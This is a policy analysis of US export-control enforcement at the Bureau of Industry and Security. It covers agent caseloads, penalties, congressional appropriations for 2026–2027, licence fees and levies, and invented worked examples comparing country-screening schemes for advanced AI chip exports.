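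An investigation can end in an administrative penalty or a criminal prosecution. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose an administrative fine without proving that the company knew it was breaking the rules, although knowledge usually means a larger fine. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant acted wilfully. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a person from taking part in American exports. BIS reports that it took nearly 70 administrative actions in fiscal year 2024, of which 42 were denial orders against people who had already been convicted in court.

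Agents have far more work than this suggests. The budget request reports that each agent handles an average of 26 cases and 19 leads. Elsewhere, it gives 23 cases per field agent and does not explain the difference. Comparable agents at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations handle 6 to 10 cases, according to the request.

An agent with 1,800 working hours a year could spend 40 hours, or one working week, on each of those 45 cases and leads. That is very little for a scheme involving shell companies in three countries. Agents must concentrate on a few cases and leave others untouched, and BIS acknowledged that the workload kept them from addressing many potential violations. The comparison with the FBI is uncertain, because a "case" can be anything from one suspicious parcel to the Super Micro investigation, and it is unclear from the request whether the agencies count cases in the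 same way.

The Senate staff also criticised BIS for making too little use of its powers. In January 2024 BIS had promised larger fines, but it had announced none by December. It had never penalised a company for a "knowing" violation based on the company's awareness of a high probability of diversion, a standard that lets BIS act against exporters who ignore warning signs.

BIS has since imposed larger fines. Peters cited a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, and a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. Both had supplied companies on the Entity List. BIS also fined Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers to listed companies within the same country, a kind of diversion that does not appear in customs data. These cases show that BIS can now punish large companies, but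 none involved smuggled AI chips.

The maximum administrative fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Applied Materials paid the maximum, which implies goods worth about $126 million. Peters argued that the limit is too low to deter violators. Whether it is depends on how often BIS catches them:

Average fine = chance of a penalty × 2 × value of the goods

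If BIS imposed the maximum fine, twice the value of the goods, on a quarter of violations, the average fine per violation would be half that value. If it penalised one in ten, the average would be a fifth, and a smuggler with a larger profit margin would still make money on average. Prison sentences and seized goods add to the deterrent. But doubling the chance of a penalty raises the average fine as much as doubling the maximum does, so the number of checks and agents matters as much as the maximum fine.

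### How weak checking affects licensing

A licensing officer at BIS headquarters may receive a second application for the same Malaysian company. A recent check of the first 50 servers would be useful evidence. Without one, the officer can refuse the application, which may punish an honest buyer; ask for a pre-licence check, which adds delay, especially in a country that depends on visiting teams; or trust the documents, most of which come from the buyer and the exporter.

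Officers must usually decide on applications without a visit. BIS processed more than 45,000 applications in 2024, according to the House amendment. Even if all 1,440 checks had been pre-licence checks, they would have covered only about 3 percent of those applications. The watch list doesn't make up for the missing visits, because a company that BIS has never visited cannot have failed a check.

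A check also reduces the risk only as far as it can detect deception. If ten of 100 similar applicants plan to resell their chips to China and checks expose five of them, five of the remaining 95 are still smugglers. The risk for an applicant with a clean result has fallen from 10 percent to about 5 percent, which may still be too high for a large order.

Licence conditions depend on checks too. Without a follow-up check, BIS may never learn that the Malaysian company has moved the servers without permission. Under a 2025 change in the law, BIS must report to congressional committees every year on end-use checks and on licence applications involving listed companies, as Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) explains.

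## What Congress pays for and whether more is needed

More visits to foreign buyers would require more officers, and BIS can hire them only if Congress provides the money. The President has asked for a large increase two years in a row. The table lists those requests separately from the amounts the appropriations committees proposed and the amounts that became law.

| Fiscal year | President's request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted | Positions |
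|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | – | – | About $94 million | 403 funded |
| 2024 | – | – | – | $191 million | 585 funded |
| 2025 | – | – | – | $191 million | – |
| 2026 | $303 million | $303 million | $211 million | $235 million | 830 requested |
| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414 million | None by 8 December 2026 | 1,077 requested |

### Where the growth after 2013 went

BIS's annual funding grew by $97 million, or 104 percent, between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, according to GAO's 2025 review. After inflation, the increase was 52 percent. About $58 million of the new money came in 2022 and 2023, when Congress paid for stronger controls on Russia and for the office that looks for foreign threats in technology Americans buy.

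That office received 104 of the 182 positions BIS gained. Export Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247, while Export Administration, which decides licence applications, went from 217 to 218.

BIS processed 37,943 licence applications in 2023, up from 24,782 in 2013, and its rulings on whether a particular shipment needed a licence rose from 2,222 to 3,411. Over the same period, requests to classify products fell by a third, and reviews of which department controls an item fell from 1,203 to 191. Across these four tasks, Export Administration handled about 34 percent more cases in 2023 than in 2013, with almost the same number of people. This total is a crude measure of workload because it counts a quick classification the same as a difficult licence.

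Export Enforcement's positions rose by 44 percent and its end-use checks by 46 percent. These figures do not show that enforcement has kept up with its workload better than licensing has. Exporters decide how many license applications BIS receives, but the number of end-use checks is limited by officers' time and might have been the same even if smuggling had tripled.

### Requests and appropriations since 2025

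Congress gave BIS $191 million again for fiscal year 2025, but the agency may not have been able to spend it all. In March 2025 the White House budget office announced that it would block about $3 billion of federal money, including some $20 million from BIS, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025). This was probably the $20 million of BIS's appropriation that Congress had labelled emergency spending, which a president can withhold by declining to agree that there is an emergency.

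Two months later, the same administration asked for $303 million for 2026. Kessler defended the request before a House subcommittee as a matter of national security (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). The House committee's bill matched the request (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025). The Senate committee voted 19–10 for a bill with $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). The final figure was $235 million, so BIS received $44 million of the $112 million increase it had sought.

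For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* again matches the request, at $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft dated 12 November, would provide $414.2 million. The gap is $36 million, down from $92 million a year earlier, so a large increase looks likely if Congress passes a full-year bill.

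It had not done so by 8 December. A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, as Smith (2026) explained in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*. The House's *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027. It would provide full-year money only for Congress, military construction and veterans, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). BIS would meanwhile keep roughly its 2026 rate of funding.

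The delay shortens the time for hiring. If Congress granted the full $450 million on 19 March, BIS would have a little over six months left in the fiscal year to recruit, vet and train several hundred people. The Senate draft would let BIS keep $94 million for as long as it needs, but the agency would have to commit the rest by 30 September or lose it. Even a generous appropriation for 2027 would therefore probably produce few experienced agents before 2028.

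### What the 2027 request would buy

Most of the increase would go to enforcement. Under Secretary Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that enforcement funding would rise from $122 million to $301 million, and enforcement positions from 299 to 669. The cost per position in the table is funding divided by positions.

| Part of BIS | New money | New positions | Cost per position |
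|---|---|---|---|
| Export Enforcement | $179 million | 370 | $484,000 |
| Technical experts in Export Administration | $11.7 million | 38 | $308,000 |
| Tariff investigations ("Section 232") in Export Administration | $19.8 million | 40 | $495,000 |
| Office for information and communications technology | None | None | – |
| Remainder of the increase | About $4.5 million | – | – |
| Total | $215 million | 448 | – |

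The 370 enforcement positions include 290 special agents and 23 support specialists, who together would cost nearly $152 million, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list another 57 positions for finding leads and preparing cases. These three groups add up to 370, so the 40 additional officers abroad, who would bring the overseas total from 25 to 65, must be among the 290 agents.

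The request would add 448 positions at BIS, for a total of 1,077. That implies a starting point of about 629, so the agency would grow by 71 percent in a year. Enforcement's share of the agency's money would rise from 45 percent in 2024 to 67 percent. Kessler did not ask for more money for the technology office, because he expects its rule on connected cars to become routine.

The request also includes more new money for tariff investigations than for the technical experts. Both are part of Export Administration, so the division's budget could grow by more than $30 million without adding anyone to decide licence applications.

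### Does the split fit the licensing load?

According to the published descriptions, none of the new positions is for a licensing officer. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) found that the request mentions neither the licence backlog nor better guidance for exporters, and advised the firm's clients not to expect faster approvals even if Congress approved the full amount.

The 38 technical experts would support investigations and testify in court, but there may be too few of them even for that. In its 2026 budget request, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that 33 technical staff supported about 150 criminal investigators. It asked for 193 more agents and 19 more experts, which it described as the minimum needed to keep a similar ratio. The arithmetic does not work:

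- Existing ratio: 150 ÷ 33 ≈ 4.5 agents per expert
- Ratio after the 2026 request: 343 ÷ 52 ≈ 6.6 agents per expert
- Experts needed for 193 new agents at the existing ratio: 193 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 42

The 2027 request has the same problem. At the 2025 ratio, 290 new agents would need about 64 experts, and BIS has asked for 38. If the new agents ask as many technical questions as their colleagues do, Export Administration will need the equivalent of 26 experts beyond the 38 to answer them. The agents would probably turn to the engineers who review licence applications, so a larger enforcement unit could slow down licensing.

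It could also lead to more applications, because a company that sees a competitor pay $252 million has a reason to apply for a licence when it is unsure whether it needs one, or at least to ask BIS.

The split is defensible, since more licensing officers would not speed up applications waiting for the agency's leadership. BIS also wrote in its 2026 request that it would cut unnecessary licence requirements and move staff to the riskiest transactions, which could have reduced the work. But it has since added licence requirements for five countries and for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

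Adding staff on the licensing side would be fairly cheap. At $308,000 per position, 7 percent of the enforcement increase would pay for about 40 people in Export Administration, roughly as many as have left since early 2025. BIS may not need new money to replace those who left, because a position keeps its funding when an employee leaves, but it does need to recruit people and persuade them to stay.

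### The case for more money

The administration's argument is mainly about enforcement. Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit was spread too thin and should be "orders of magnitude larger". The President's *Budget 2027* promised hundreds of new special agents to stop the theft of American innovation. Roll Call reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick called BIS the front line against Chinese attempts to obtain the best American chips.

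The evidence for this is fairly good. By BIS's own count, its agents carry several times as many cases as their counterparts elsewhere, and it has no resident officer in dozens of countries. The agency is also small compared with the trade it polices. The server orders in the Super Micro case alone were allegedly worth about $2.5 billion, more than ten times BIS's appropriation for 2026.

The $215 million increase also has support from outside the administration. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that protested against the blocked funds in 2025, organised a letter to the leaders of both appropriations committees. In it, ARI (2026) praised the increase and urged Congress to grant it.

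The conservative Heritage Foundation had supported the previous year's request in *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, noting that Export Administration had just 218 employees to review more than 30,000 applications a year. That is about 140 applications per employee, although many of those employees work on tariffs or write regulations. The figure is a good argument for more licensing staff, but 226 of the 245 positions in that request were in enforcement. Members of Congress who hear that BIS is overwhelmed by licence applications could easily vote for a budget that does almost nothing to ease that workload.

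### Is money the constraint?

Critics who blame the agency's management rather than its funding have a strong case on licensing. Export Administration had about as many positions in 2014, when BIS decided applications in 23 days, as in 2024. Since 2025, its leaders have paused some applications, reviewed others personally and lost experienced staff. None of this resulted from a small appropriation, and the appropriation rose in 2026.

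Sheppard Mullin also cites reports that BIS told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. A five-minute call can settle a question that would otherwise take a formal letter and several weeks' wait, so such an instruction makes each application more work for both sides. Miller & Chevalier observed that BIS engaged less with the public over the same period. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, and CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* also describe less outreach, combined with tougher enforcement. Outreach is one of the cheapest ways to prevent violations by companies that want to obey the rules, though it does not stop smugglers.

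BIS is also constrained by its data systems, which it needs money to replace, but not very much. GAO reported that the agency's 2025 budget request included $3.5 million to begin modernising its information technology, about the annual cost of seven of the new enforcement positions. Fully replacing the systems would cost much more, but even $35 million would be less than a fifth of the increase requested for 2027. If analysts still spend most of their time looking for data, as employees estimated in 2022, better software might free more working hours than the 57 new positions for leads and cases would add.

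Congress could also bring in outside expertise. In June 2026, Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim introduced a bill that would create technical advisory committees to review controls on chips, AI, robotics and other technologies, as ExecutiveGov reported. Such committees could tell BIS which chip thresholds are outdated, but they could not read individual applications, and members who work for chip companies would have a stake in their own advice.

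The two explanations apply to different halves of the agency. Only more agents or fewer cases would reduce the investigators' workload, but hiring would do little to move applications that the leadership is holding back.

### Why nobody knows the right size

BIS last made a long-term plan for its whole workforce in 2016. The plan measured how often staff did each task and how long it took, and recommended how the agency should grow from 2018 to 2022. GAO found no mention of it in BIS's budget requests after 2017. The agency could not say whether anybody had used it, because the employees involved had left.

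Federal guidance advises agencies to plan their workforce two to three years ahead, but BIS decides each year what to ask for. It told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged longer forecasts, and it argued in its 2026 request that its workload depends on many things outside its control. Both points are true. BIS asked for a $112 million increase and got $44 million, so it has good reason to doubt the value of a five-year plan.

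But knowing how long each application takes is more useful when the number of applications is uncertain. BIS could ask its officers to log their time for a few months, then calculate the staff it would need for 25,000 or 45,000 applications.

In March 2024, BIS produced what it called a workload assessment and said it had used a staffing model for its numbers. GAO asked for the analysis, but the material it received did not include the model. A contractor had made a proper estimate for the technology office, but not for licensing or enforcement. The Department of Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to develop a long-term plan.

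BIS made its enforcement request partly to bring the average caseload per agent down from 23 to between 6 and 10, the range at comparable agencies. At 23 cases each, 150 agents handle 3,450 cases. Dividing those cases among 343 agents would give each about 10, the top of the range.

The calculation assumes that the number of cases would stay the same. But new agents would presumably look for new violations, and 40 more officers abroad would send home more leads, so caseloads might hardly fall. The money would not be wasted, since BIS would be investigating violations that it now ignores. However, the caseload target cannot determine how many agents are enough. That requires deciding which violations deserve an investigation and estimating how many there are. Estimates of chip smuggling are uncertain by a factor of five or more, and chips are only part of the agents' work.

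The published documents don't show whether $450 million is too little for enforcement or more than BIS can usefully spend in the first year. Congress could reduce the risk of providing the wrong amount by making part of the money conditional on a completed workforce plan. It could also phase in the new positions over two or three years, which would suit the pace at which the agency can train people.

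### Would fines repay the cost?

Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. According to Sheppard Mullin, he said they bring in 3 to 10 times their cost each year. Recent penalties give some support to the lower figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* put civil and criminal penalties at about $324 million in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. Sheppard Mullin counted more than $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal year 2026.

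The table compares these totals with the enforcement budget. It assumes that enforcement cost as much in 2025 as in 2024, because the agency's total appropriation did not change. For 2026, it uses six and a half months' worth of the budget.

| Period | Penalties | Enforcement budget | Penalties ÷ budget | The same without the largest named case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $16 million | $86 million | 0.2 | – |
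| 2025 | $324 million | $86 million | 3.8 | 2.7 (without Cadence) |
| October 2025 to mid-April 2026 | $258 million | $66 million | 3.9 | 0.1 (without Applied Materials) |

Enforcement more than covered its cost in the two later periods, but in 2026 it did so because of one settlement, $252 million from Applied Materials, which made up about 98 percent of the civil penalties in those months. In 2024, which had no similar case, penalties came to less than a fifth of the budget.

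The agency's longer-term figure is harder to believe. In its 2026 request, BIS said that each special agent had generated an average of more than $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. Even with only 100 agents, that would be $330 million a year, slightly more than the 2025 total, which BIS presents as exceptional. BIS names two large cases in the request, $1.19 billion from the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2017 (BIS gives 2018) and $300 million from the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023. Together, they would account for less than five years of penalties at that rate. BIS may have been counting penalties in cases it shared with other agencies.

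New agents may also bring in less in penalties than current ones. BIS presumably already puts its best people on the most valuable cases, so additional agents would work on smaller or harder ones. With a budget of $301 million, enforcement would need $903 million in penalties a year to reach the bottom of Lutnick's range, or between three and four cases the size of Applied Materials. Recovering the budget increase alone would take $179 million a year in extra penalties, which one such case a year would cover. BIS might manage that in some years, but new investigations can take years to produce a settlement.

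Some of the future increase in fines may come from two proposed changes in the law rather than from more staff. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) note that Peters, the head of Export Enforcement, has asked Congress to raise the flat limit on civil fines towards the $1.2 million allowed under the law on arms exports. BIS also wants ten years instead of five to bring a case.

More fundamentally, fines are a poor measure of how well BIS protects chips. The largest came from established companies that could afford to pay and had reputations to defend. A smuggler with shell companies and a warehouse of replicas may have no assets that an American court can reach, so an agent who wanted to maximise revenue would investigate the established company rather than the smuggler. Fines would also fall to zero if enforcement deterred every violation.

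### Where the money goes

BIS cannot spend the fines it imposes. Federal law requires officials to deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury unless Congress has made an exception, and civil penalties for export violations go there. Most criminal fines go to the Crime Victims Fund, which pays for victim compensation and services. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* tells the Department of Justice to keep reminding its lawyers that they can direct fines and other penalties to the fund.

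"Pays for itself" is therefore a claim about the government's accounts as a whole. The Applied Materials settlement gave BIS no additional money for hiring. BIS's annual report also compares penalties "imposed" in 2025 with those "collected" in 2024, but the amount imposed can exceed the amount collected because an agency sometimes suspends part of a fine or never receives it.

Congress could let BIS keep a share of the penalties it collects. The agency would then have more money after a year of large penalties, but it could not responsibly use that money to hire permanent staff, since penalties can fall from hundreds of millions of dollars to $16 million. It would also have a financial reason to pursue rich defendants over dangerous ones. Penalty money would be better suited to one-time purchases, such as a new database, than to salaries.

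### Licence fees

Charging exporters for licences would provide steadier income, but Congress would first have to change the Export Control Reform Act, which bars BIS from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. BIS's appropriation lets it keep certain payments for materials and services, but BIS explains this as a way to use contributions it receives under a 1961 law on educational and cultural exchange, so the clause is no substitute for a licence fee.

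The sums involved would be small for a chip exporter. Spread over the 30,500 applications that BIS processed in 2025:

- The 38 technical experts would cost $11.7 million ÷ 30,500 ≈ $380 per application.
- Export Administration's whole 2024 budget would cost $74.2 million ÷ 30,500 ≈ $2,400.
- The full $215 million increase for 2027 would cost about $7,000.

If an H200 costs around $30,000, the 400 chips in the Malaysian order are worth $12 million, and a fee of $2,400 is 0.02 percent of the price. For a university sending a $5,000 instrument to a colleague abroad, the same fee would be almost half the shipment's value. A sensible fee would rise with the value of the goods or, for chips, with their computing power.

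Other agencies already use fees to fund their work. In its bill, the House committee expects the Drug Enforcement Administration to receive $676.4 million in fees for its Diversion Control Program, which tries to keep legal drugs out of illegal markets. Fees also cover the Patent and Trademark Office's entire $5.16 billion budget. The Senate draft would let the International Trade Administration, another part of the Department of Commerce, keep $12 million in fees as an explicit exception to the rule that agencies must pay such money into the Treasury.

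The closest model is the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which licenses exports of weapons. Companies that make or export arms must register with it every year and pay a fee, and these fees fund much of its work. The fee is higher for companies that receive more approvals. Unlike a charge for each application, an annual registration fee doesn't tempt companies to skip applications they ought to make. An annual fee would be harder to introduce at BIS, whose rules apply to a much wider range of companies, many of which rarely need a licence.

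Fees have two drawbacks that their supporters tend to overlook. Congress may subtract the expected income from BIS's appropriation, as it does with the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, in which case exporters would pay more and BIS would have no more money. An agency that depends on application fees also loses income whenever it abolishes a licence requirement, so BIS would have a reason to keep requirements it no longer needs.

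### A levy on chip sales

The government has tried to take a share of some chip sales. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December, President Trump announced that H200 sales to China could go ahead in return for a 25 percent share. Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the administration turned the charge into an import tariff in January 2026. It can collect the tariff when chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China.

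Tariff revenue, like fines, goes to the Treasury. The tariff had raised nothing from H200 sales to China by late April, when Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that Nvidia had not yet sold any of the chips there.

If Congress did set the money aside for BIS, a 25 percent charge would cover the $215 million increase after $860 million of sales, or nearly 29,000 H200s at $30,000 each. The agency would then depend on sales to the country it most wants to keep advanced chips from, and refusing a licence would reduce its budget. A small charge on a manufacturer's worldwide sales of advanced chips would avoid this conflict, because the income would hardly depend on any single licence. A 0.2 percent charge would raise $200 million on every $100 billion of sales. Congress would have to pass a new law for that too, and design the charge so that courts did not treat it as a tax on exports.

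## Running a simpler country scheme with fewer staff

Until BIS gets more money, it could try to operate with fewer staff. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that SIA, the chip makers' association, doubted BIS would have the resources to run the AI Diffusion Rule while the administration was shrinking the federal government.

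BIS could reduce the work of sorting countries and orders in at least five ways. Each saves time by leaving something unexamined, and smugglers will look for these gaps.

### Assess only the largest importers

Most countries buy few advanced chips. If BIS ranked countries by imports once a year and opened files only on the top few, its analysts could skip the customs records, company registers and court cases of all the others.

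The possible error is limited because a country cannot leak more chips than it receives. If 30 small importers take 40,000 chips a year between them, ignoring them would let at most 40,000 chips leak each year, and probably far fewer. But the limit stays low only while those countries' imports stay small, and a new smuggling route can multiply a small country's imports within months. BIS would also have to count chips by where they arrive rather than where Nvidia sends its invoices.

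### Restrict a short list of countries

A short list saves licensing work as well as research, because exporters to unlisted countries don't have to apply. The five-country list of November 2026 works this way. Its weakness is that BIS treats every unlisted country as an acceptable risk without necessarily having looked at it.

A government may also not know how to get its country off the list. In August 2025, a former BIS official suggested that Malaysia's new controls could persuade Washington to loosen its chip restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025). Fifteen months later, BIS put Malaysia on the list. Malaysia's enforcement may have fallen short, but without a published analysis, Malaysian officials have to guess what would get the country removed.

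### Reuse existing country groups

Using existing country groups requires no new research and little drafting. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* explains that when BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it could immediately fall back on groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Exporters already knew which countries were in those groups.

However, the ready-made country groups don't match diversion risk well, and moving a country between groups also changes its treatment for many other goods. When BIS promoted the UAE to A:5, it had to write special chip provisions to keep the promotion from going further than intended. Writing them used up some of the time that the groups are supposed to save.

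### Score countries from public data

BIS could instead give each country a few points every quarter, mostly from published figures, and carry out a full review only when the total reaches a trigger. One possible score gives a point for each of these:

- Chip imports grew by more than half in a year.
- The country's record of server exports to China differs from China's record of the same trade by more than 10 percent.
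- Imports exceed what the country's known data centres could hold.
- Prosecutors have brought a new smuggling case involving the country.
- The government refused or delayed an American end-use check, which BIS would know from its own files.

If two points triggered a review, Malaysia's surge in imports and the fraud case in Singapore would have qualified it for one by mid-2025, more than a year before BIS restricted it. But it is easy to design a score that catches a known case. The same indicators would flag some countries that are only building data centres, and they might have missed Brazil.

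Nuclear inspectors have tried something similar. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It then began to adjust its checks to a broad range of information about each state. This experience supports using several kinds of evidence and being cautious about trade statistics, which consist mostly of what companies chose to declare.

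### Exempt small orders

Many applications may concern only a few chips, so exempting small orders could remove much of the queue while still requiring licences for most of the computing power. But a large buyer could pretend to be many small ones. The Diffusion Rule included such an exemption, with a limit of about 1,700 H200s, and rebuilding.tech counts it among the major gaps in the controls.

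An exemption can still require exporters to identify themselves. Britain has an open licence for certain defence exports below a minimum threshold, but exporters must register first and state where officials can inspect their records, according to the UK government's *NTE 2026/19* (2026).

### A worked example with 40 countries

Suppose BIS has to decide which of 40 countries need licences for advanced chips. All the numbers in this example are invented.

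| Kind of country | Number | Chips imported by each | Share diverted | Total diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, risky | 3 | 100,000 | 10% | 30,000 |
| Medium-sized, risky | 3 | 20,000 | 15% | 9,000 |
| Small, risky | 2 | 2,000 | 25% | 1,000 |
| Others | 32 | 10,000 on average | 0.5% | 1,600 |

Together the countries import 684,000 chips a year, of which 41,600 are diverted. BIS does not know in advance what share of each country's imports is diverted. A full assessment takes 300 hours per country and always gives the right answer, which is a generous assumption. A licence requirement stops half of a country's diversion. The average order is for 400 chips, and an officer spends eight hours on each application. An official has 1,500 working hours a year.

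With a full yearly assessment, BIS examines all 40 countries and requires licences for the eight risky ones. With a short list, it assesses and restricts only the three large risky countries. With a triggered score, an analyst spends three hours per country each quarter, or 480 hours a year, and the results prompt ten full reviews. Five are false alarms. The other five identify the three large risky countries and two of the medium-sized ones, so BIS misses three risky countries. In the last row of the table, BIS assesses no countries and requires a licence everywhere.

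| Scheme | Countries needing licences | Hours assessing countries | Hours deciding applications | Full-time staff | Chips still diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full yearly assessment | 8 | 12,000 | 7,280 | 12.9 | 21,600 |
| Short list | 3 | 900 | 6,000 | 4.6 | 26,600 |
| Triggered score | 5 | 3,480 | 6,800 | 6.9 | 23,600 |
| Licences everywhere | 40 | 0 | 13,680 | 9.1 | 20,800 |

Moving from the short list to the triggered score takes 3,380 more hours and stops 3,000 more chips, or about one hour for each additional chip. Moving on to the full assessment takes another 9,000 hours and stops another 2,000 chips, or four and a half hours for each additional chip.

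Perhaps surprisingly, requiring licences everywhere needs fewer staff than the full assessment and stops slightly more diversion. The 32 harmless countries would produce 800 applications, which take 6,400 hours to decide, but BIS would spend 9,600 hours establishing that those countries are harmless. The break-even point is easy to calculate:

300 hours per assessment ÷ 8 hours per application ≈ 38 applications a year

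Assessing a country in full saves BIS no staff time if the assessment would take longer than processing the country's licence applications, even if it shows that exports to the country need no licences.

This doesn't make worldwide licensing a good idea. It would cover about 642,000 chips that go to lawful users, compared with 304,000 under the triggered score. The departments of Defense, Energy and State would also have to review many more cases. The staffing comparison also depends on order size. If the average order were for 100 chips instead of 400, worldwide licensing would need about 36 staff and the triggered score about 20.

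### When smugglers change country

Some smugglers would respond to a BIS restriction on their country by setting up a company in an unlisted one, which the table does not account for. The public cases do not show how often this happens, but they show that traffickers can use several countries at once and move large quantities quickly. Rajaraman and colleagues cite an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia processors reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At that rate, smugglers could move $4 billion worth through a new route before it was found in a yearly review.

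Suppose that half of the chips blocked by each scheme go through unlisted countries instead. Under a yearly assessment or a short list that nobody updates, the new routes stay open for the whole year. Under the triggered score, BIS notices the unusual imports and restricts those countries after six months, which stops half of the rerouted chips from then on.

| Scheme | Diverted before rerouting | Rerouted chips that get through | Total diverted |
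|---|---|---|---|
| Full yearly assessment | 21,600 | 10,000 | 31,600 |
| Short list | 26,600 | 7,500 | 34,100 |
| Triggered score | 23,600 | 6,750 | 30,350 |
| Licences everywhere | 20,800 | 0 | 20,800 |

The triggered score now does slightly better than the full assessment because it reacts sooner, even though it misses three risky countries. This advantage would nearly disappear if BIS took nine months instead of six to restrict the new countries. Two extra reviews would also add 600 hours to the work the score requires.

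Under the November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Secretary of Commerce can respond to a new route by adding countries to the list, but someone has to notice the route first. That is easiest in a small country, where an additional 4,000 chips might triple imports. In a country that imports 100,000, the same increase would look like ordinary growth.

Random audits can find routes that trade figures don't show. Avellar and Grunewald describe one version in which officials or auditors pick exported chips at random and trace them through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records. They rate its effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents, but it is not invasive and software can do much of the reading.

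Another proposal is to ask buyers to send particular chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate within a day or two. A buyer whose chips are in China would struggle to comply. The burden on honest buyers should be small, since one study found that a large computing centre already replaced about nine in every 2,000 processors each year. BIS would first need a register of the chips' serial numbers and owners, and the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

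To limit the cost, Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. That makes sense for known routes, but an audit meant to detect displacement must also include countries that nobody suspects.

### When smugglers split their orders

Suppose 600 of the 850 applications under the triggered score are for 100 chips or fewer, and these orders average 40 chips. Exempting them would save 4,800 hours of work, more than three officers' worth, and would free only 24,000 of the 340,000 chips from the licence requirement.

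A smuggler who wants 3,000 chips could then use several companies, each within the limit. How many depends on the threshold:

- At 1,700 chips per buyer: 3,000 ÷ 1,700, rounded up = 2 companies
- At 100 chips per buyer: 3,000 ÷ 100 = 30 companies

A low threshold therefore makes splitting more troublesome, and it also makes random audits much more effective. If BIS audits 5 percent of exempt buyers each year, the chance of picking at least one of the smuggler's companies is:

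- With 2 companies: 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%
- With 30 companies: 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

If auditors recognise only half of the false companies they examine, the chance of exposing at least one of the 30 falls to about 53 percent. That would still worry most smugglers, particularly if the companies share a director, address or bank account that leads investigators to the others.

The limit should apply to a buyer's total for the year, since a company could otherwise order 100 chips every week. BIS should add together orders from companies with the same ultimate owner, and orders bound for the same data centre. BIS should also set the limit in TPP, so that the limit doesn't become more generous with each new generation of chips. A hundred H200s have a combined TPP of about 1.6 million, so eight buyers at that limit could together exceed the 12 million TPP at which the data-centre control applies.

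That control counts linked sites together. It also has no minimum for American content, as Morrison Foerster points out, so a supplier cannot avoid it by building American chips into a foreign-made server.

Adding up orders can lead to double counting. SIA complained that the Diffusion Rule, combined with another rule on chip factories, might count the same wafers and chips several times against national limits as they moved between countries during production. BIS could avoid this by counting a chip only when it reaches the final user.

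### Open general licences in Britain and the EU

Britain has long used open general licences, which are cheaper to administer than individual ones. Any exporter can register for one and then ship specified goods to listed countries without applying each time, much as under an American licence exception. In 2025, companies filed 14,849 applications for standard individual licences and made 1,192 registrations for open general export licences, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026).

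In June 2026, Britain merged two of these permissions into one licence for dual-use goods and added South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and the British Overseas Territories. Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026) reports that the government expects this to save exporters more than 500 individual applications a year. That is about 3 percent of the 2025 total, and the share of staff time saved is probably smaller, because these are the easy cases. The government blamed its slow decisions in 2025 more on a rise in complex applications than on the total number.

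The annual report shows that British officials completed 2,865 applications in 2025 by telling the exporter that no licence was necessary. That is more than five times the number that the new licence should save, and clearer guidance might prevent some of them. The government has begun to assess similar complex applications in batches, and one of its advisory teams is testing an automated tool for sorting cases.

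#### The work that moves to inspectors

Exporters accept inspections in return for the convenience. The UK government's *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026) requires them to keep records for at least four years, and they can lose the licence if they ignore a warning. They may not ship to a customs free zone, or to a listed country if they know the goods will move on to an unlisted one.

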